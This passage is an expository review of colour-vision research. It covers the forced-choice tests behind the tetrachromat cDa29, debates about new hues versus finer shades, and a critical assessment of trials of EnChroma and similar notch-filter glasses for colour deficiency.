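Jordan and colleagues looked for strong tetrachromacy in 24 women who had to be carriers of deuteranomaly, because they had deuteranomalous children, and in seven carriers of protanomaly. They also tested 22 controls. As a group, the carriers made ordinary Rayleigh matches, but one of them, cDa29, rejected every mixture of red and green as a match for the yellow.

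A person with ordinary vision and very high standards could also refuse the match as she did, so the forced-choice version was the more important test. In each trial, a disc two degrees wide flashed three times, for 150 milliseconds each time, with 300 milliseconds of darkness between flashes. Two flashes were a pure orange light (590 nm), and one was a mixture of red (670 nm) and green (546 nm). The woman pressed a button to show which flash was the mixture, guessing if necessary.

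The computer combined ten proportions of red and green with nine brightnesses of orange and, after practice, presented each of the 90 combinations three times. A person with normal vision should fail to distinguish the red-green mixture from the orange somewhere on this grid, near her own Rayleigh match. A strong tetrachromat should always be able to distinguish them, because her M, L′ and L cones all respond to these lights, so a match would have to satisfy three equations with only two quantities to adjust.

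A person might still find the mixture by some other cue. The most obvious is brightness, and carriers may differ from other people in how bright they find red and green. The test therefore used nine levels of orange, so that one would be close to equal brightness whatever the woman's own sensitivity. The eye also bends different wavelengths by different amounts, which could create a coloured fringe, so a ring of flickering coloured noise covered the edge of the disc. The participants also wore headphones playing white noise. Jordan has recalled that an earlier volunteer worked out the right answers from the clicks of the shutters.

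Of the 18 carriers of deuteranomaly who took the test, 17 slowed down and made errors in one region of the grid, as the controls and all seven carriers of protanomaly did. The remaining carrier, cDa29, made no errors. She answered on average 1.22 seconds after the first flash began, less than a fifth of a second after the last one ended, and was about equally quick across the grid.

Luck is unlikely to explain cDa29's result. At a perfect match, someone who is guessing will pick the right flash three times in a row once in 27 attempts, on average. To get cDa29's result by luck, a person would have to do this at every one of the neighbouring combinations where other people fail. cDa29 was just as accurate when she was retested two months later.

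She could have passed without four-dimensional vision if her retina were a patchwork, with normal cones in some areas and deuteranomalous cones in others. One kind of patch would then always detect a mixture that the other missed. The disc might have looked blotchy to her in that case, but when the experimenters asked, she said it did not. On this point they had to rely on her report of what she saw, which they had otherwise taken care to avoid.

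### The same women and the painted disks

Nine of the carriers also rated the 15 disks. The team chose women whose sons had narrow matching ranges, reasoning that their two similar pigments were likely to be furthest apart. For four of the nine, including cDa29, the ratings gave maps with a second axis that followed the deuteranomalous ratio.

| Test | Carriers of deuteranomaly who took it | Result pointing to a fourth dimension |
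|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Rayleigh match | 24 | 1 rejected every mixture |
| Forced choice between flashes | 18 | 1 made no errors |
| Ratings of painted disks | 9 | 4 gave the extra axis |

The usual figure of one tetrachromat among 24 carriers is a little misleading, because six of the 24 never took the decisive forced-choice test and 15 never saw the disks. One in 18 is a better figure for that test, but both samples are far too small to show how common such women are.

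The three other women with the extra axis all failed the forced-choice test, as people with normal colour vision do. Perhaps they have a faint extra signal that helps with painted disks, which are larger and stay in view, but not with brief flashes. Or some of the correlations may be due to chance, since the team tested several for each woman without correcting for multiple comparisons. No control produced such an axis, which is some evidence against chance. The axis was clearest in cDa29, with a correlation of 0.83.

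Her sons' results make hers more convincing. Her two deuteranomalous sons separated the X and Y disks, and her third son, who has normal vision, did not. Her own map combined the dimension her deuteranomalous sons used with the one her third son used.

Gene sequencing suggested that her M, L′ and L pigments peak at about 530, 545 and 557 nm. The 12 nm gap between L′ and L is wide for pigments of this kind, but it does not explain her ability by itself, because another carrier with the same gap failed the forced-choice test, though her map had the extra axis. A third woman, with an 11 nm gap, had unremarkable results on both tests. A fourth had a gap of only 4 nm, and her map still had the extra axis. The number and arrangement of the cones may matter as much as the gap, and an earlier measurement suggested that L-type cones dominate cDa29's retina. Jordan told the magazine Discover that researchers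 do not know what makes her different from most women with four cone types.

### When a cone makes no difference

Most of these women gained nothing measurable from an extra type of cone. The carriers certainly differ from the controls in their genes, and therefore in their retinas, but as a group they made no fewer errors. *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision*, a 2026 review, suggests that the cortex probably doesn't wire the extra signal into a separate colour channel. The review warns that adding a receptor may therefore not be enough to extend human vision.

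The experiment could have missed a slight gain. With only three trials at each combination, a woman who could tell two lights apart half the time and guessed otherwise would still be wrong a third of the time, and her results might look much like everyone else's. The test would also miss weak tetrachromacy. A receptor difference can therefore have small effects without adding a new dimension of colour, and whether we count it as a functional difference depends on the test, as it did with Hurvich's pure greens.

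The results also give us reason to distrust reports that two colours look the same. A person who says this may have compared them carelessly, set a low standard for sameness, or had a weak impression of a difference that she didn't trust. If she has to choose on every trial, and each choice has a right answer, a low standard can't hide her ability to tell the colours apart. People can also be biased towards saying that two lights differ. In an experiment that Jordan and Mollon published in 1993, eight carriers refused to accept any match on a large disc. But a refusal shows only that a person calls two lights different, and she may do so because she knows they might be.

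Repeated failure to tell two lights apart in a forced-choice test is much better evidence that they look the same to the person tested. If they had looked different, the person could have used the difference to answer. This inference requires enough trials and a willing participant, and it holds only for the conditions of the test. Two lights that match in a 150-millisecond flash might look different when shown for longer.

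Success does not show as directly that the lights looked different in colour, because the person may have used brightness or the edges, or guessed well without any clear impression. cDa29's disk ratings therefore matter, because they show that the extra information affects how different she says two colours are, as well as which button she presses.

### How many tetrachromats there might be

Estimates of how many women could be tetrachromats vary enormously because researchers disagree about which kind of fourth cone would be sufficient. Some women have both common versions of the L pigment, which differ slightly. If 62% of X chromosomes carry one version and 38% the other, the proportion of women with both is $1-(0.62^2+0.38^2)$, or about 47%. Kimberly Jameson and her co-workers have argued that these women may see more colours than other people. Jordan and Mollon doubt that such a small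 difference can produce a noticeable signal, and focus instead on women with a hybrid pigment whose peak sensitivity is far from those of both normal pigments. They estimate that 3.9 million women in the United Kingdom carry a hybrid gene but only 48,585 have the full 12 nm of separation.

Much of the evidence for the larger group comes from a task in which people look at a projected spectrum and draw lines between its bands of colour. Twenty-three women with both common versions of the L pigment marked ten bands on average, compared with 7.6 for other women and 7.3 for men. The task asks for an opinion, so no answer is wrong. Jordan and Mollon cite an experiment in which people with normal vision saw 25 or 30 bands instead of seven when more lines divided the spectrum, apparently because the lines created new contrasts of brightness.

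Jordan and Mollon admit, however, that their recruiting may have missed the best candidates. They found carriers through colour-deficient sons, and families notice a son's deficiency most easily when it is severe. The men whose L′ and L pigments are furthest apart may pass every clinical test, so nobody would think to invite their mothers or daughters.

In *Theory of Human Tetrachromatic Color Experience and Printing*, Lee, Jennings and colleagues (2024) offer a more hopeful explanation for the shortage. They suggest that many women could have richer colour vision but have never noticed it, because the colours around them rarely vary in a way that only a fourth cone can detect. They worked out which colours such a woman should be able to distinguish. For people with three cone types, the hues form a circle, running from red through yellow, green and blue and back through purple. For someone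 with four independent signals, they should form the surface of a sphere. The team then built a prototype printer from an inkjet machine and a library of fountain-pen inks, and used it to make four-cone versions of the hue-sorting test and the dotted plates. This could make it much easier to look for tetrachromats, because printed plates can be used in places where laboratory instruments are impractical.

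A simulation gives some reason for doubt. *A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision* (2024) modelled a brain that learns colour from the signals of its cones, and exposed it to three sets of images. With a human fourth cone, the model did not develop four-dimensional colour vision from natural scenes, or even from images full of colours from the predicted hue sphere. It did so only from images in which each cone's signal could take any value independently of the others, which no real light can produce because the cones' sensitivities overlap. With a fourth cone like a pigeon's, whose sensitivity overlaps less with those of the other three, the model developed four-dimensional vision from all three sets.

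If the model is right, a lifetime among tetrachromatic prints might not help. But the model is hard to reconcile with cDa29, who can make the extra distinctions even though she has presumably lived among the same colours as everyone else. Either her cones are better placed than the simulated ones, or real brains can learn from weaker signals than the model can.

*The ecological collapse of color* (2026) further supports the general point about the environment. It argues that extra receptor types create a larger space of possible hues, but that natural spectra never fill it. This would help explain how a woman could have a fourth dimension of colour vision and find little use for it. Ordinary life would also be a poor test of whether she has one.

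### New colours or finer shades

If cDa29 does have four-dimensional colour vision, she might see finer shades of familiar colours. Two shades of orange might look the same to other people, while to her one looks slightly redder and the other slightly yellower. Or she might see a colour that nobody else has seen. Thompson, in *Novel Colours* (1992), defines a novel colour as one whose hue resembles red, green, yellow and blue in the way they resemble one another, but is not reddish, greenish, yellowish or bluish.

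The argument that cDa29 sees a new colour starts from the Rayleigh match. As the mixture goes from all red to all green, its colour passes smoothly through every orange and yellow, but cDa29 never finds a mixture that matches the pure orange light. The series has no gaps, so the colour she sees in the pure light must lie outside it and, on this argument, must be a new hue.

This conclusion is hasty, because familiar colours vary in strength and brightness as well as hue. The orange light might look to her like a strong orange and the mixture like a paler one. Some of the women who refused matches in 1993 said things that would fit either view. One said that the mixture was "simply the wrong kind of orange". Another said that it turned rather pink when she added red, and pink is a familiar colour, usually a pale red.

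For lights between green and red, cDa29 has three useful cone signals. Familiar colours also vary in three ways, so they can account for everything she did in the forced-choice test. They would not be enough if she can use all four signals across the whole spectrum, because a four-dimensional space cannot be mapped continuously into a three-dimensional one without some different points being mapped to the same point. Colours would then have to vary for her in a fourth way, though this need not be a new hue in Thompson's sense. But no one has tested her with a wide enough range of lights to establish that she can use all four signals across the spectrum.

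Some people argue instead by analogy with colour blindness that a fourth cone type should add a new pair of basic hues. Red-green dichromats are supposed to see only blues and yellows, and the third cone type to add red and green. The analogy relies on knowing what dichromats see, which Hering and Helmholtz disagreed about. It also assumes that each channel comparing cone signals produces a pair of basic hues, but the channels that physiologists find early in the visual system do not correspond closely to red against green or blue against yellow.

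A 2025 experiment gives a reason not to infer hues directly from cone signals. Scientists from Berkeley and Seattle used a laser to stimulate people's cones in a pattern that ordinary light cannot produce. News reports announced a new colour, but in Gonville & Caius College's *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (2025), Mollon called it a teal more saturated than the ones we normally see. The unprecedented signal seems to have produced an extreme version of a familiar hue. However, these observers had the usual three cone types and the usual channels, so a fourth cone might still have a different effect.

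The painter Concetta Antico is the best-known candidate for tetrachromacy. Jameson, Winkler and colleagues (2015), in *The Veridicality of Color*, found her more sensitive than three comparison participants to subtle differences in a range of colours. Antico says that she sees lilac, violet and emerald where other people see grey. Her use of familiar colour names suggests that she sees finer shades of familiar colours rather than new colours. But she learned those names from people with three cone types, as Locke's two men learned "blue" and "yellow" from their neighbours, so she could be using them for new colours too.

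Her paintings cannot settle the question either. Jordan and Mollon point out that if she reproduced exactly the differences that only she can see, other people would be unable to see them on the canvas. Part of the testing also used an ordinary screen, whose three primaries cannot isolate a fourth cone, just as they cannot isolate melanopsin.

The philosopher C. L. Hardin doubted that cDa29 sees new hues, and regretted that nobody had asked her what her experience is like. Her answer would have the same problem as Antico's. It would be more useful to have her rate how similar colours look, using lights mixed from at least four primaries instead of the 15 disks, and chosen so that her four cone signals vary independently. If her ratings fitted a three-dimensional map as well as other people's do, there would be little reason to think she sees a new colour. If they needed a fourth dimension,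 finer shades of familiar colours could not explain them.

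## Do EnChroma glasses improve colour discrimination?

Nobody can yet give a person an extra type of cone, but tinted glasses can change the light that reaches the cones they have. The American company EnChroma has sold such glasses since 2012, and videos of colour-blind people crying when they first put them on have made the glasses famous. Most experiments have found little or no improvement in wearers' ability to tell colours apart, at least in the first half-hour. But several of these experiments could easily have missed a modest improvement, and some of the improvements found in other experiments probably come from differences in brightness.

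### What the filter does to the light

EnChroma lenses are notch filters, which remove narrow bands of wavelengths and pass most of the rest. Gómez-Robledo, Valero and colleagues (2018), in *Do EnChroma glasses improve color vision for colorblind subjects?*, found three such bands in the lens they measured, one of them at 594 nm. Red-green vision depends on the difference between L and M cone responses, and this yellow-orange light makes those responses more alike by stimulating both cones strongly.

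The dilution is worst for people whose two cone types are nearly alike. For example, a deuteranomalous observer with L cones and the shifted cone from the Rayleigh calculation might compare two lights that each contain one unit of pure yellow (590 nm). The first light also contains one unit of green (545 nm). The second also contains 22.7 units of red (670 nm), enough to stimulate the L cones as much as the green does. The observer looks at both lights through a filter that passes 10% of the light at 590 nm and 80% at other wavelengths.

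| Light | L cone | Shifted cone | Shifted cone ÷ L cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and yellow, no filter | 1.85 | 1.82 | 0.98 |
| Red and yellow, no filter | 1.85 | 1.53 | 0.83 |
| Green and yellow, with filter | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| Red and yellow, with filter | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The two ratios differ by 0.16 without the filter and by 0.27 with it. The filter removes most of the yellow that the lights share, so the green and red affect the ratios more. But it also cuts the L cones' response by more than half, which could matter in dim light.

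The same table shows why the filter can't do this for a deuteranope, who has the L cones but not the shifted ones. His L cones respond equally to the two lights without the filter and equally with it, and his S cones hardly respond to either. In general, a filter multiplies the energy $E_i$ in each band of the spectrum by some fraction $T_i$ before the light reaches the eye. A deuteranope's cone responses become

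$$L=\sum_i l_iT_iE_i,\qquad S=\sum_i s_iT_iE_i .$$

A dichromat wearing the glasses still has only two cone responses to each light, so his colour vision still has two dimensions. But the filter changes which lights he confuses, so the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Do color blindness correcting glasses work* puts it too strongly when it says the glasses will not change colour perception for people who lack a cone type.

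A dichromat could get more than two cone responses to a light by looking at it twice, with and without a filter, or by wearing a filter over one eye only. Colour-blind people have used such methods since the nineteenth century. EnChroma glasses have the same filter over both eyes, so a wearer who keeps them on can't make either comparison.

### Breaking a match without adding a hue

A notch filter has a dramatic effect on the Rayleigh match. Take the match worked out earlier for a normal observer, between pure 590 nm yellow and a mixture of red and green. The imaginary filter passes 10% of the yellow and 80% of the mixture:

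| Half of the disc | L response | M response | M ÷ L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either half, no filter | 0.893 | 0.453 | 0.51 |
| Yellow, with filter | 0.089 | 0.045 | 0.51 |
| Mixture, with filter | 0.714 | 0.362 | 0.51 |

The two halves matched before, and now the mixture stimulates both cone types eight times as strongly as the yellow does. Anyone can see the difference, including a dichromat, who can pick the brighter half. But the balance between the cones is the same in both halves, so neither has gained a new hue. Making the yellow eight times brighter restores the match.

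The glasses can produce both a functional and a perceptual difference without improving anyone's red-green vision. A wearer might give the two halves different colour names, because a dim yellow beside a much brighter one tends to look brown.

Gómez-Robledo and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to use an anomaloscope with the glasses. The anomaloscope's yellow light falls close to the filter's notch, so the readings made no sense and they had to drop the test.

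### Colours that the filter merges

A filter can also hide differences that were obvious without it. Suppose one light is pure green, and another is the same green with an equal amount of yellow added. For a normal observer, the ratio of the L response to the M response is 0.97 for the first light and 1.28 for the second, so the second looks much yellower. Through the filter, the ratios are 0.97 and 1.02, so the difference in hue is only about a sixth as large. The difference in brightness also shrinks, because the added yellow raises the L response by 93% without the filter but only 12% with it.

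No filter avoids this completely. A filter changes how the three cone responses depend on the light, but there are still only three responses, so there are at least as many ways as before to change a light without changing any of them. Any filter that breaks some matches therefore creates others. Such a filter can still be useful if the colours it separates are common in daily life, or important to the wearer, and the colours it merges are not.

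People with normal colour vision have the most colour discrimination to lose by wearing EnChroma glasses. Pattie, Aston and Jordan (2022), in *Do EnChroma glasses improve performance on clinical tests for red-green color deficiencies?*, gave 24 of them the 100 Hue test. Their average error score rose from 46.5 without the glasses to 72.7 with them. A computer model that arranged the test's coloured caps as well as the cone signals allowed showed a similar rise in error score, from 40 to 72.

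Some of these errors may occur because the glasses change the order of the hues, not because the wearer can't tell the caps apart. The 100 Hue test scores a person's arrangement against the order a normal eye sees without a filter. A wearer who can tell every cap apart could therefore be marked wrong for arranging them correctly as she sees them. This could also happen to colour-deficient wearers, so the test could miss a real improvement in their discrimination.

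### How much a filter could help

Nascimento and Foster (2022), in *Information gains from commercial spectral filters in anomalous trichromacy*, calculated how much three commercial filters might help outdoors. They used 50 scenes recorded with a camera that captures the spectrum at each point. For each scene, they calculated the cone responses of an anomalous trichromat, added random noise, and worked out how much information the noisy responses carried about the surfaces. One extra bit of information doubles the number of surfaces the person can tell apart by colour alone, so a gain of 0.20 bits multiplies it by $2^{0.20}$, or about 1.15.

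| Observer and surfaces | Better EnChroma filter | Vino filter | Normal pigment instead of the shifted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protanomalous, outdoor scenes | +9% | −6% | +42% |
| Deuteranomalous, outdoor scenes | +15% | +1% | +27% |
| Protanomalous, Munsell colour chips | +39% | +38% | +138% |
| Deuteranomalous, Munsell colour chips | +27% | +103% | +97% |

The EnChroma filter modestly improves colour discrimination outdoors, but the improvement is smaller in dim light or when the person's two pigments are more alike. The brain can't add to the information it gets from the cones, although it might make better use of it.

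The Vino filter, from another company, doubled the number of Munsell chips (a standard set of painted samples) that the simulated deuteranomalous observer could distinguish. It made no reliable difference in outdoor scenes, so testing it only on the chips would give a very misleading idea of how useful it was.

Another model, in *Predicted effectiveness of EnChroma multi-notch filters for enhancing color perception* (2024), is more favourable. It predicts that the filters increase red-green contrast under a range of conditions, much more for deuteranomalous than for protanomalous people. It also predicts that they work better on real surfaces in broad-spectrum light than on screens. This makes sense because a screen usually makes yellow by mixing red and green light. Most of that light is already outside the notch, so the filter has little to remove.

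### Álvaro's five tasks

Álvaro and colleagues, working in Cambridge and in Braga, Portugal, ran the most varied experiment on people. They tested 16 colour-deficient adults, using an anomaloscope to identify four protanopes, four deuteranopes, four protanomalous people and four deuteranomalous people. Of 20 adults with normal colour vision, 15 also wore EnChroma glasses. The other five wore a Variantor filter, which its maker sells as a simulation of colour blindness.

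Everyone did the tasks with and without a filter, after ten minutes to get used to it. Some wore the filter first and others second, which stops practice from favouring either condition. Two of the tasks were the Ishihara plates and the 100 Hue test. The other three took colour vision further from the clinic:

- **Finding a coloured square.** The square appeared on the left or right of a screen filled with grey discs, and the person had to say which side it was on. The computer made the colour weaker until the person could no longer find it, and repeated this for 16 hues. The brightness of the discs varied at random, so that brightness would not give the square away.
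- **Naming colours.** The person named squares of the same 16 hues at three strengths, using 11 common colour words. An answer was correct if it was the one that people with normal vision gave most often.
- **Sorting game pieces.** The person sorted 144 wooden pieces from the board game *Catan* into six colours. As a control, they also sorted them into three shapes.

EnChroma glasses produced no significant improvement in the colour-deficient group on four of the five tasks. The average error score on the 100 Hue test fell from 141 to 126, a drop that could have been due to chance. The glasses made no overall difference to how strong a colour had to be before people could find it, or to how well they named colours. They also slowed sorting by colour, which took 2.5 times as long as sorting by shape without the glasses and 3.0 times as long with them.

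The exception was the Ishihara test, where average errors fell from 18.1 to 16.3. The drop was statistically reliable, but nobody came close to passing. Eight colour-deficient children, who were less likely to know the test or what the glasses were for, showed no significant change.

### Brightness as a false cue

Álvaro and colleagues suspect that the glasses helped with the plates by making some dots lighter or darker. Ishihara plates use dots of varying lightness to mask such differences, but the variation is limited. Based on the contrasts the team reports, the lightest areas are about 1.4 times as bright as the darkest, compared with 1.6 times in the task with the coloured square. The plates also look the same every time, whereas the computer changed its discs at random from trial to trial. The benefit disappeared when the variation in brightness was stronger.

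This comparison is inconclusive because the tests also differ in medium. The plates are printed and the coloured square was on a screen, where notch filters should have less effect anyway. A better test would raise only the brightness noise on printed plates.

Results from dichromats are stronger evidence for a false cue. In *Characterizing the Effects of Enchroma Glasses on Color Discrimination*, protanopes were the only colour-deficient group that clearly improved on a similar set of dotted plates. Protanopes have no L cones, so the filter cannot have strengthened a comparison between L and M cones. They must have used a difference in brightness or a blue-yellow difference, both of which they could already see. In the same experiment, the glasses made everyone worse at naming cyan.

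Álvaro and colleagues also looked at each type of dichromat separately and found that, with the glasses, the protanopes got worse at finding one reddish hue and the deuteranopes got better at finding one greenish hue. The team again attributes both changes to brightness. If that is right, the random discs did not completely mask brightness differences. The eight anomalous trichromats, for whom EnChroma designs its lenses, showed no significant change for any hue.

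However, the experiment tested only four people with each condition. The team estimated that it would have needed 39 deuteranomalous and 62 protanomalous people to confirm the largest improvements it saw in those groups. With samples that large, some of the losses at other hues would probably have become significant too. The experiment is good evidence against a large general benefit, but it could easily have missed gains as small as those Nascimento and Foster predict.

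### Making normal observers perform like protanopes

The Variantor filter's effects were large enough to detect with only five people. The filter mainly passes light between 540 and 600 nm and removes much of the longer-wavelength light that L cones respond to far more strongly than M cones do. The L cones still work, but most of the light that stimulates them also stimulates the M cones.

| Task | Normal observers, no filter | Same observers, Variantor |
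|---|---|---|
| Ishihara errors | 0.5 | 18.3 |
| 100 Hue error score | 68 | 210 |
| Average threshold for finding the square | 0.0028 | 0.0088 |
| Colours named correctly | 82% | 30% |
| Time to sort pieces by colour | 157 seconds | 269 seconds |

Every wearer scored as strongly protan on the Ishihara test. Their thresholds rose significantly only for the reds and blue-greens that protanopes confuse with grey, and for hues next to them. The Variantor wearers took 269 seconds to sort the pieces, close to the 290 seconds that real protanopes took without a filter. Judging by the statistics, only three or four of the five wearers took some of the tests, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

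A filter can therefore make a person with normal colour vision perform like someone with protanopia by removing information from the light. No filter can do the reverse, because it cannot supply the missing type of cone.

The experiment compared only what people could do. It did not test the maker's claim that Variantor shows people with normal vision what the world looks like to a protanope. The wearers still had L cones, and brains that had spent a lifetime comparing their signals with those from M cones, and the filter tinted everything. Helmholtz and Hering could both have accepted the scores and still disagreed about what protanopes see.

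### Why the trials disagree

Moreland and colleagues cast doubt on coloured filters in 2010, before EnChroma's glasses went on sale. According to Pattie and colleagues, Moreland's team calculated how 43 filters from five manufacturers would spread out or squeeze together the colours of painted samples for anomalous trichromats. Most filters squeezed the colours together, and none spread them out enough to be useful. Most also failed a safety standard for seeing traffic lights. The calculations used two standard observers, one protanomalous and one deuteranomalous, so they could not show how much real people vary.

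The table below compares the main trials on people. The last, *Effects of Notch Filters in Correcting Color Vision Deficiency* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), tested filters the researchers made themselves, not EnChroma lenses.

| Trial | Colour-deficient people | Anomalous trichromats | Main measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastey and colleagues, 2016 | 27 | 8 | Thresholds on a screen | No significant red-green gain |
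| Gómez-Robledo and colleagues | 48 | 18 | Ishihara, 100 Hue, naming | No significant gain |
| Álvaro and colleagues | 16 | 8 | Five tasks | Slightly fewer Ishihara errors |
| Pattie and colleagues | 86 | 57 | Ishihara, 100 Hue | No overall gain; better for some hues, worse for others |
| Hsu and colleagues | 12 | Unknown | 100 Hue, shorter cap test | 10 of 12 improved |

Most of the people in the first two trials were dichromats. If the glasses help only anomalous trichromats, averages over these groups would have hidden much of the benefit. But Gómez-Robledo and colleagues also reported each type separately, and found no clear improvement in any of them. They always tested people without the glasses first, and with them at least two weeks later. Practice should have improved the results with the glasses, so the lack of clear improvement is more convincing.

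In their naming test, people misnamed an average of 7.6 of 21 colours without the glasses and 7.4 with them, but they changed their answers for about eight colours. The researchers concluded that the glasses help with some colours but make others harder to name. That is plausible, but people may also change their answers from one fortnight to the next without any glasses, and the study had no second session without them to measure how often.

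The trial by Pattie and colleagues is the most likely to show a small benefit, because it included 40 deuteranomalous people, ten of them severe cases. The average 100 Hue score of the 30 milder cases improved from 205 to 187, a change that was not quite statistically significant. The scores of the protanomalous people and the protanopes got slightly worse. This difference fits the prediction that the filters work better for deuteranomaly.

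A second measure from the same test, which shows how badly people confuse colours along their worst axis, improved significantly in both deuteranomalous groups. But it improved just as much in the deuteranopes (from 3.19 to 2.68) as in the severe deuteranomalous cases (from 3.04 to 2.53). Deuteranopes can't have gained any red-green vision, so much of the improvement in the other groups may also have come from brightness or blue-yellow differences, or from practice.

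Hsu and colleagues reported the most encouraging results. Their main filter, much like the imaginary one above, blocked a band of light about 20 nm wide at 580 nm and let through 8.6% of the light at the band's centre. Error scores on the 100 Hue test fell by between 9.5% and 50% for ten of the 12 men and rose for the other two.

The design makes these improvements hard to interpret. Everyone did the test without a filter first, and nobody had taken it before. If a man did no better with the first filter, the researchers tried another, and they reported the result with the best one. Suppose the filters had no effect and scores varied by chance. A man who tried two filters would beat his first score with at least one two times out of three, and a man who tried three would do so three times out of four. Any benefit from practice would raise these odds.

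The largest improvement, 50%, was a fall from 24 errors to 12. A score of 24 is better than the average for Pattie's normal observers without glasses. Hsu and colleagues did not use an anomaloscope or Ishihara plates to establish each man's type of colour vision, and they did not test whether the group's results could be due to chance. They call their findings preliminary and say that the way they chose filters may have biased the results.

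A later experiment, *Effects of color-enhancing glasses on color vision in congenital red-green color deficiencies*, used the same screen test as Mastey's team on 51 people, who wore EnChroma and Vino glasses in turn. Both types had a statistically significant effect, but only the Vino glasses' effect was large enough to matter in practice. Pattie and colleagues suspect that an earlier improvement with Vino's lenses on this test came from brightness cues.

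### The manufacturer's reply

EnChroma now claims less for its glasses than its reputation suggests. On its *Clinical Research* page, last reviewed in August 2026, the company says that the glasses make colours more vivid and distinct for people with partial red-green deficiency, but that they do not cure colour blindness and are not for dichromats. In reply to critics, it argues that the unfavourable studies measured scores on screening tests, which the lenses are "not designed" to improve.

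Part of this reply is fair. Someone can enjoy stronger colours and still fail the Ishihara test, so what wearers say about the colours they see is a separate question. Critics have also misreported the company's claims. One version of the press release about the Granada experiment, *Scientists debunk the effectiveness of EnChroma glasses for colorblind people* (2018), said that the glasses cannot improve scores on professional screening tests, "contrary to" the company's claims. The University of Granada's version says the finding is "in agreement" with those claims. The second version is right, since EnChroma was already saying in July 2018 that it did not endorse the glasses for passing such tests.

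But the reply doesn't address all the evidence. The glasses did not significantly improve performance at finding a faint coloured square, naming colours or sorting game pieces, and none of these tasks is a screening test. In 2018 EnChroma described its product as a device "for enhancement of color discrimination", which is what these tasks measure. Its online test had also recommended the glasses to all 48 volunteers in Granada, 30 of whom turned out to be dichromats.

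The company also cites an experiment on 13 people by Jeff Rabin's team in Texas, which found immediate gains in detecting and naming colours, as well as changes after longer wear. *Minimum detectable acuity* (Rabin, Duka and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment on 15 people, in which colour-correcting lenses helped them see thin coloured lines on a screen. Each line was meant to stimulate only one type of cone, which requires the screen's light to reach the eye unchanged. But a filter dims the screen's red, green and blue by different amounts. Through the lenses, a line meant for M cones alone might also differ from its background for L cones, and might be easier to see only because the L cones detect it too.

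### What a sound test would need

Most obviously, these trials lack a convincing comparison lens. People who put on famous glasses may try harder, and any tinted lens changes the brightness of colours. The comparison lens should therefore match the real one closely in darkness and tint without changing the overlap between the L and M cones' sensitivities, and wearers should not know which lens they have. One small trial that Gómez-Robledo and colleagues describe used untinted glasses as a placebo, which anyone could have told apart from EnChroma lenses.

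Brightness has to vary at random by more than the lens can change it. Discs whose brightness varies by a factor of 1.6 would not hide the eightfold brightness difference in the filtered Rayleigh match. Surfaces with broad spectra produce much smaller differences, but the experimenter should still measure these through the lens, because colours that are equally bright to the naked eye may not be equally bright through a filter. The experimenter should also calculate the differences separately for protan and deutan observers, who differ in how bright they find reds.

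Researchers should establish each person's type of colour vision with an anomaloscope, and ideally a genetic test, before anyone puts on the glasses. They could then concentrate on anomalous trichromats and recruit enough to detect a gain of 10 or 15%. A few dichromats would be useful as controls. If they improved as much as the anomalous trichromats, the improvement would probably not be due to better red-green vision.

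Finally, researchers should test a lens on colours they did not use to design or choose it. A filter that performs well on one set of colours may fail on another, as the Vino filter did in Nascimento and Foster's calculations. Wearers can also learn cues, such as that a particular red cap looks darker than its green neighbour through the glasses. Testing them with new real surfaces, in several kinds of light, would show whether they can tell reds from greens or have only learned which ones look darker.

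## What changes after days of wearing the glasses

Most experiments on EnChroma glasses test people soon after they put the glasses on, so they could miss an effect that takes days to develop. Werner, Marsh-Armstrong and Knoblauch (2020), in *Adaptive Changes in Color Vision from Long-Term Filter Usage*, looked for such an effect in ten men aged 18 to 36. The men wore their glasses for an average of 7.7 hours a day and took the same test, without the glasses, before they started and again on days 2, 4 and about 11. By day 11, the seven anomalous trichromats with EnChroma lenses responded 71% more strongly to red-green contrast (95% confidence interval 45% to 96%).

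| Men | Lenses | Change in red-green response |
|---|---|---|
| Five deuteranomalous, two protanomalous | EnChroma | Average rise of 71% |
| One protanomalous | Plain grey, about as dark | Fall of 20%, not significant |
| Two with normal colour vision | EnChroma | No significant change |

The US National Eye Institute and French public bodies funded the researchers. EnChroma supplied the lenses, and the paper discloses that Knoblauch held shares in the company.

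### Judging which stripes look more alike

In each trial, the man saw three patches of reddish and greenish stripes, one above and two below, for half a second. The patches differed in contrast, from faint to vivid, and he pressed a button to show which of the lower two looked more like the top one. Each run used nine levels of contrast in 84 combinations. Separate runs used black-and-white stripes.

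A computer uses these choices to work out how strongly the man responds to each level of contrast. Suppose three patches produce responses of 0, 3 and 5. The middle response is closer to the strongest, so he should usually choose the strongest patch, but his judgments vary at random. The quantity he is judging is $2\times3-0-5=1$. If the noise in that quantity has a standard deviation of 1, he will choose the strongest patch 84% of the time. If all three responses double and the noise stays the same, he will choose it 98% of the time.

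Halving the noise would have the same effect as doubling the responses. The scale therefore measures how strong the differences look relative to how inconsistently the man judges them. A 71% rise could mean that the colours looked stronger, that he judged them more consistently, or both. The team divided each man's red-green result by his black-and-white result from the same day, which should remove any general improvement with practice.

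The seven men differed significantly from the other three ($p=0.008$). Ten men can be divided into groups of seven and three in 120 ways, so 1/120, or 0.008, is the smallest p-value the design allows, and the seven must have had the seven largest increases. But two of the other three had normal colour vision, so they are a poor guide to how expectation or practice affects anomalous trichromats. Only the man with grey lenses is a good comparison, and he had a one in eight chance of showing the smallest increase of the eight anomalous men by luck alone. The team did not tell the men who made the glasses or whether they had the grey lenses, but some may have guessed from the tint.

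It is unclear how long the effect lasts. One man wore his glasses only once between days 4 and 11. His response fell a little in that time but was still 72% above where it started.

### Faint differences and obvious ones

Most colour vision tests measure a threshold, the smallest difference a person can detect. The striped patches test something else, which is how strong a difference looks when it is already easy to see. The two are separate parts of the curve that the team fitted to each man's results:

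$$R(c)=R_{\max}\,\frac{c-c_0}{(c-c_0)+k} .$$

Here $c$ is the contrast of the stripes and $R$ is the response. The curve starts at $c_0$, close to the faintest contrast the man can see, and levels off towards $R_{\max}$. The constant $k$ sets how quickly it rises. The table below uses invented values of $c_0=0.2$ and $k=0.1$, and raises $R_{\max}$ by 71%, from 4 to 6.84.

| Contrast | Response before | Response after |
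|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

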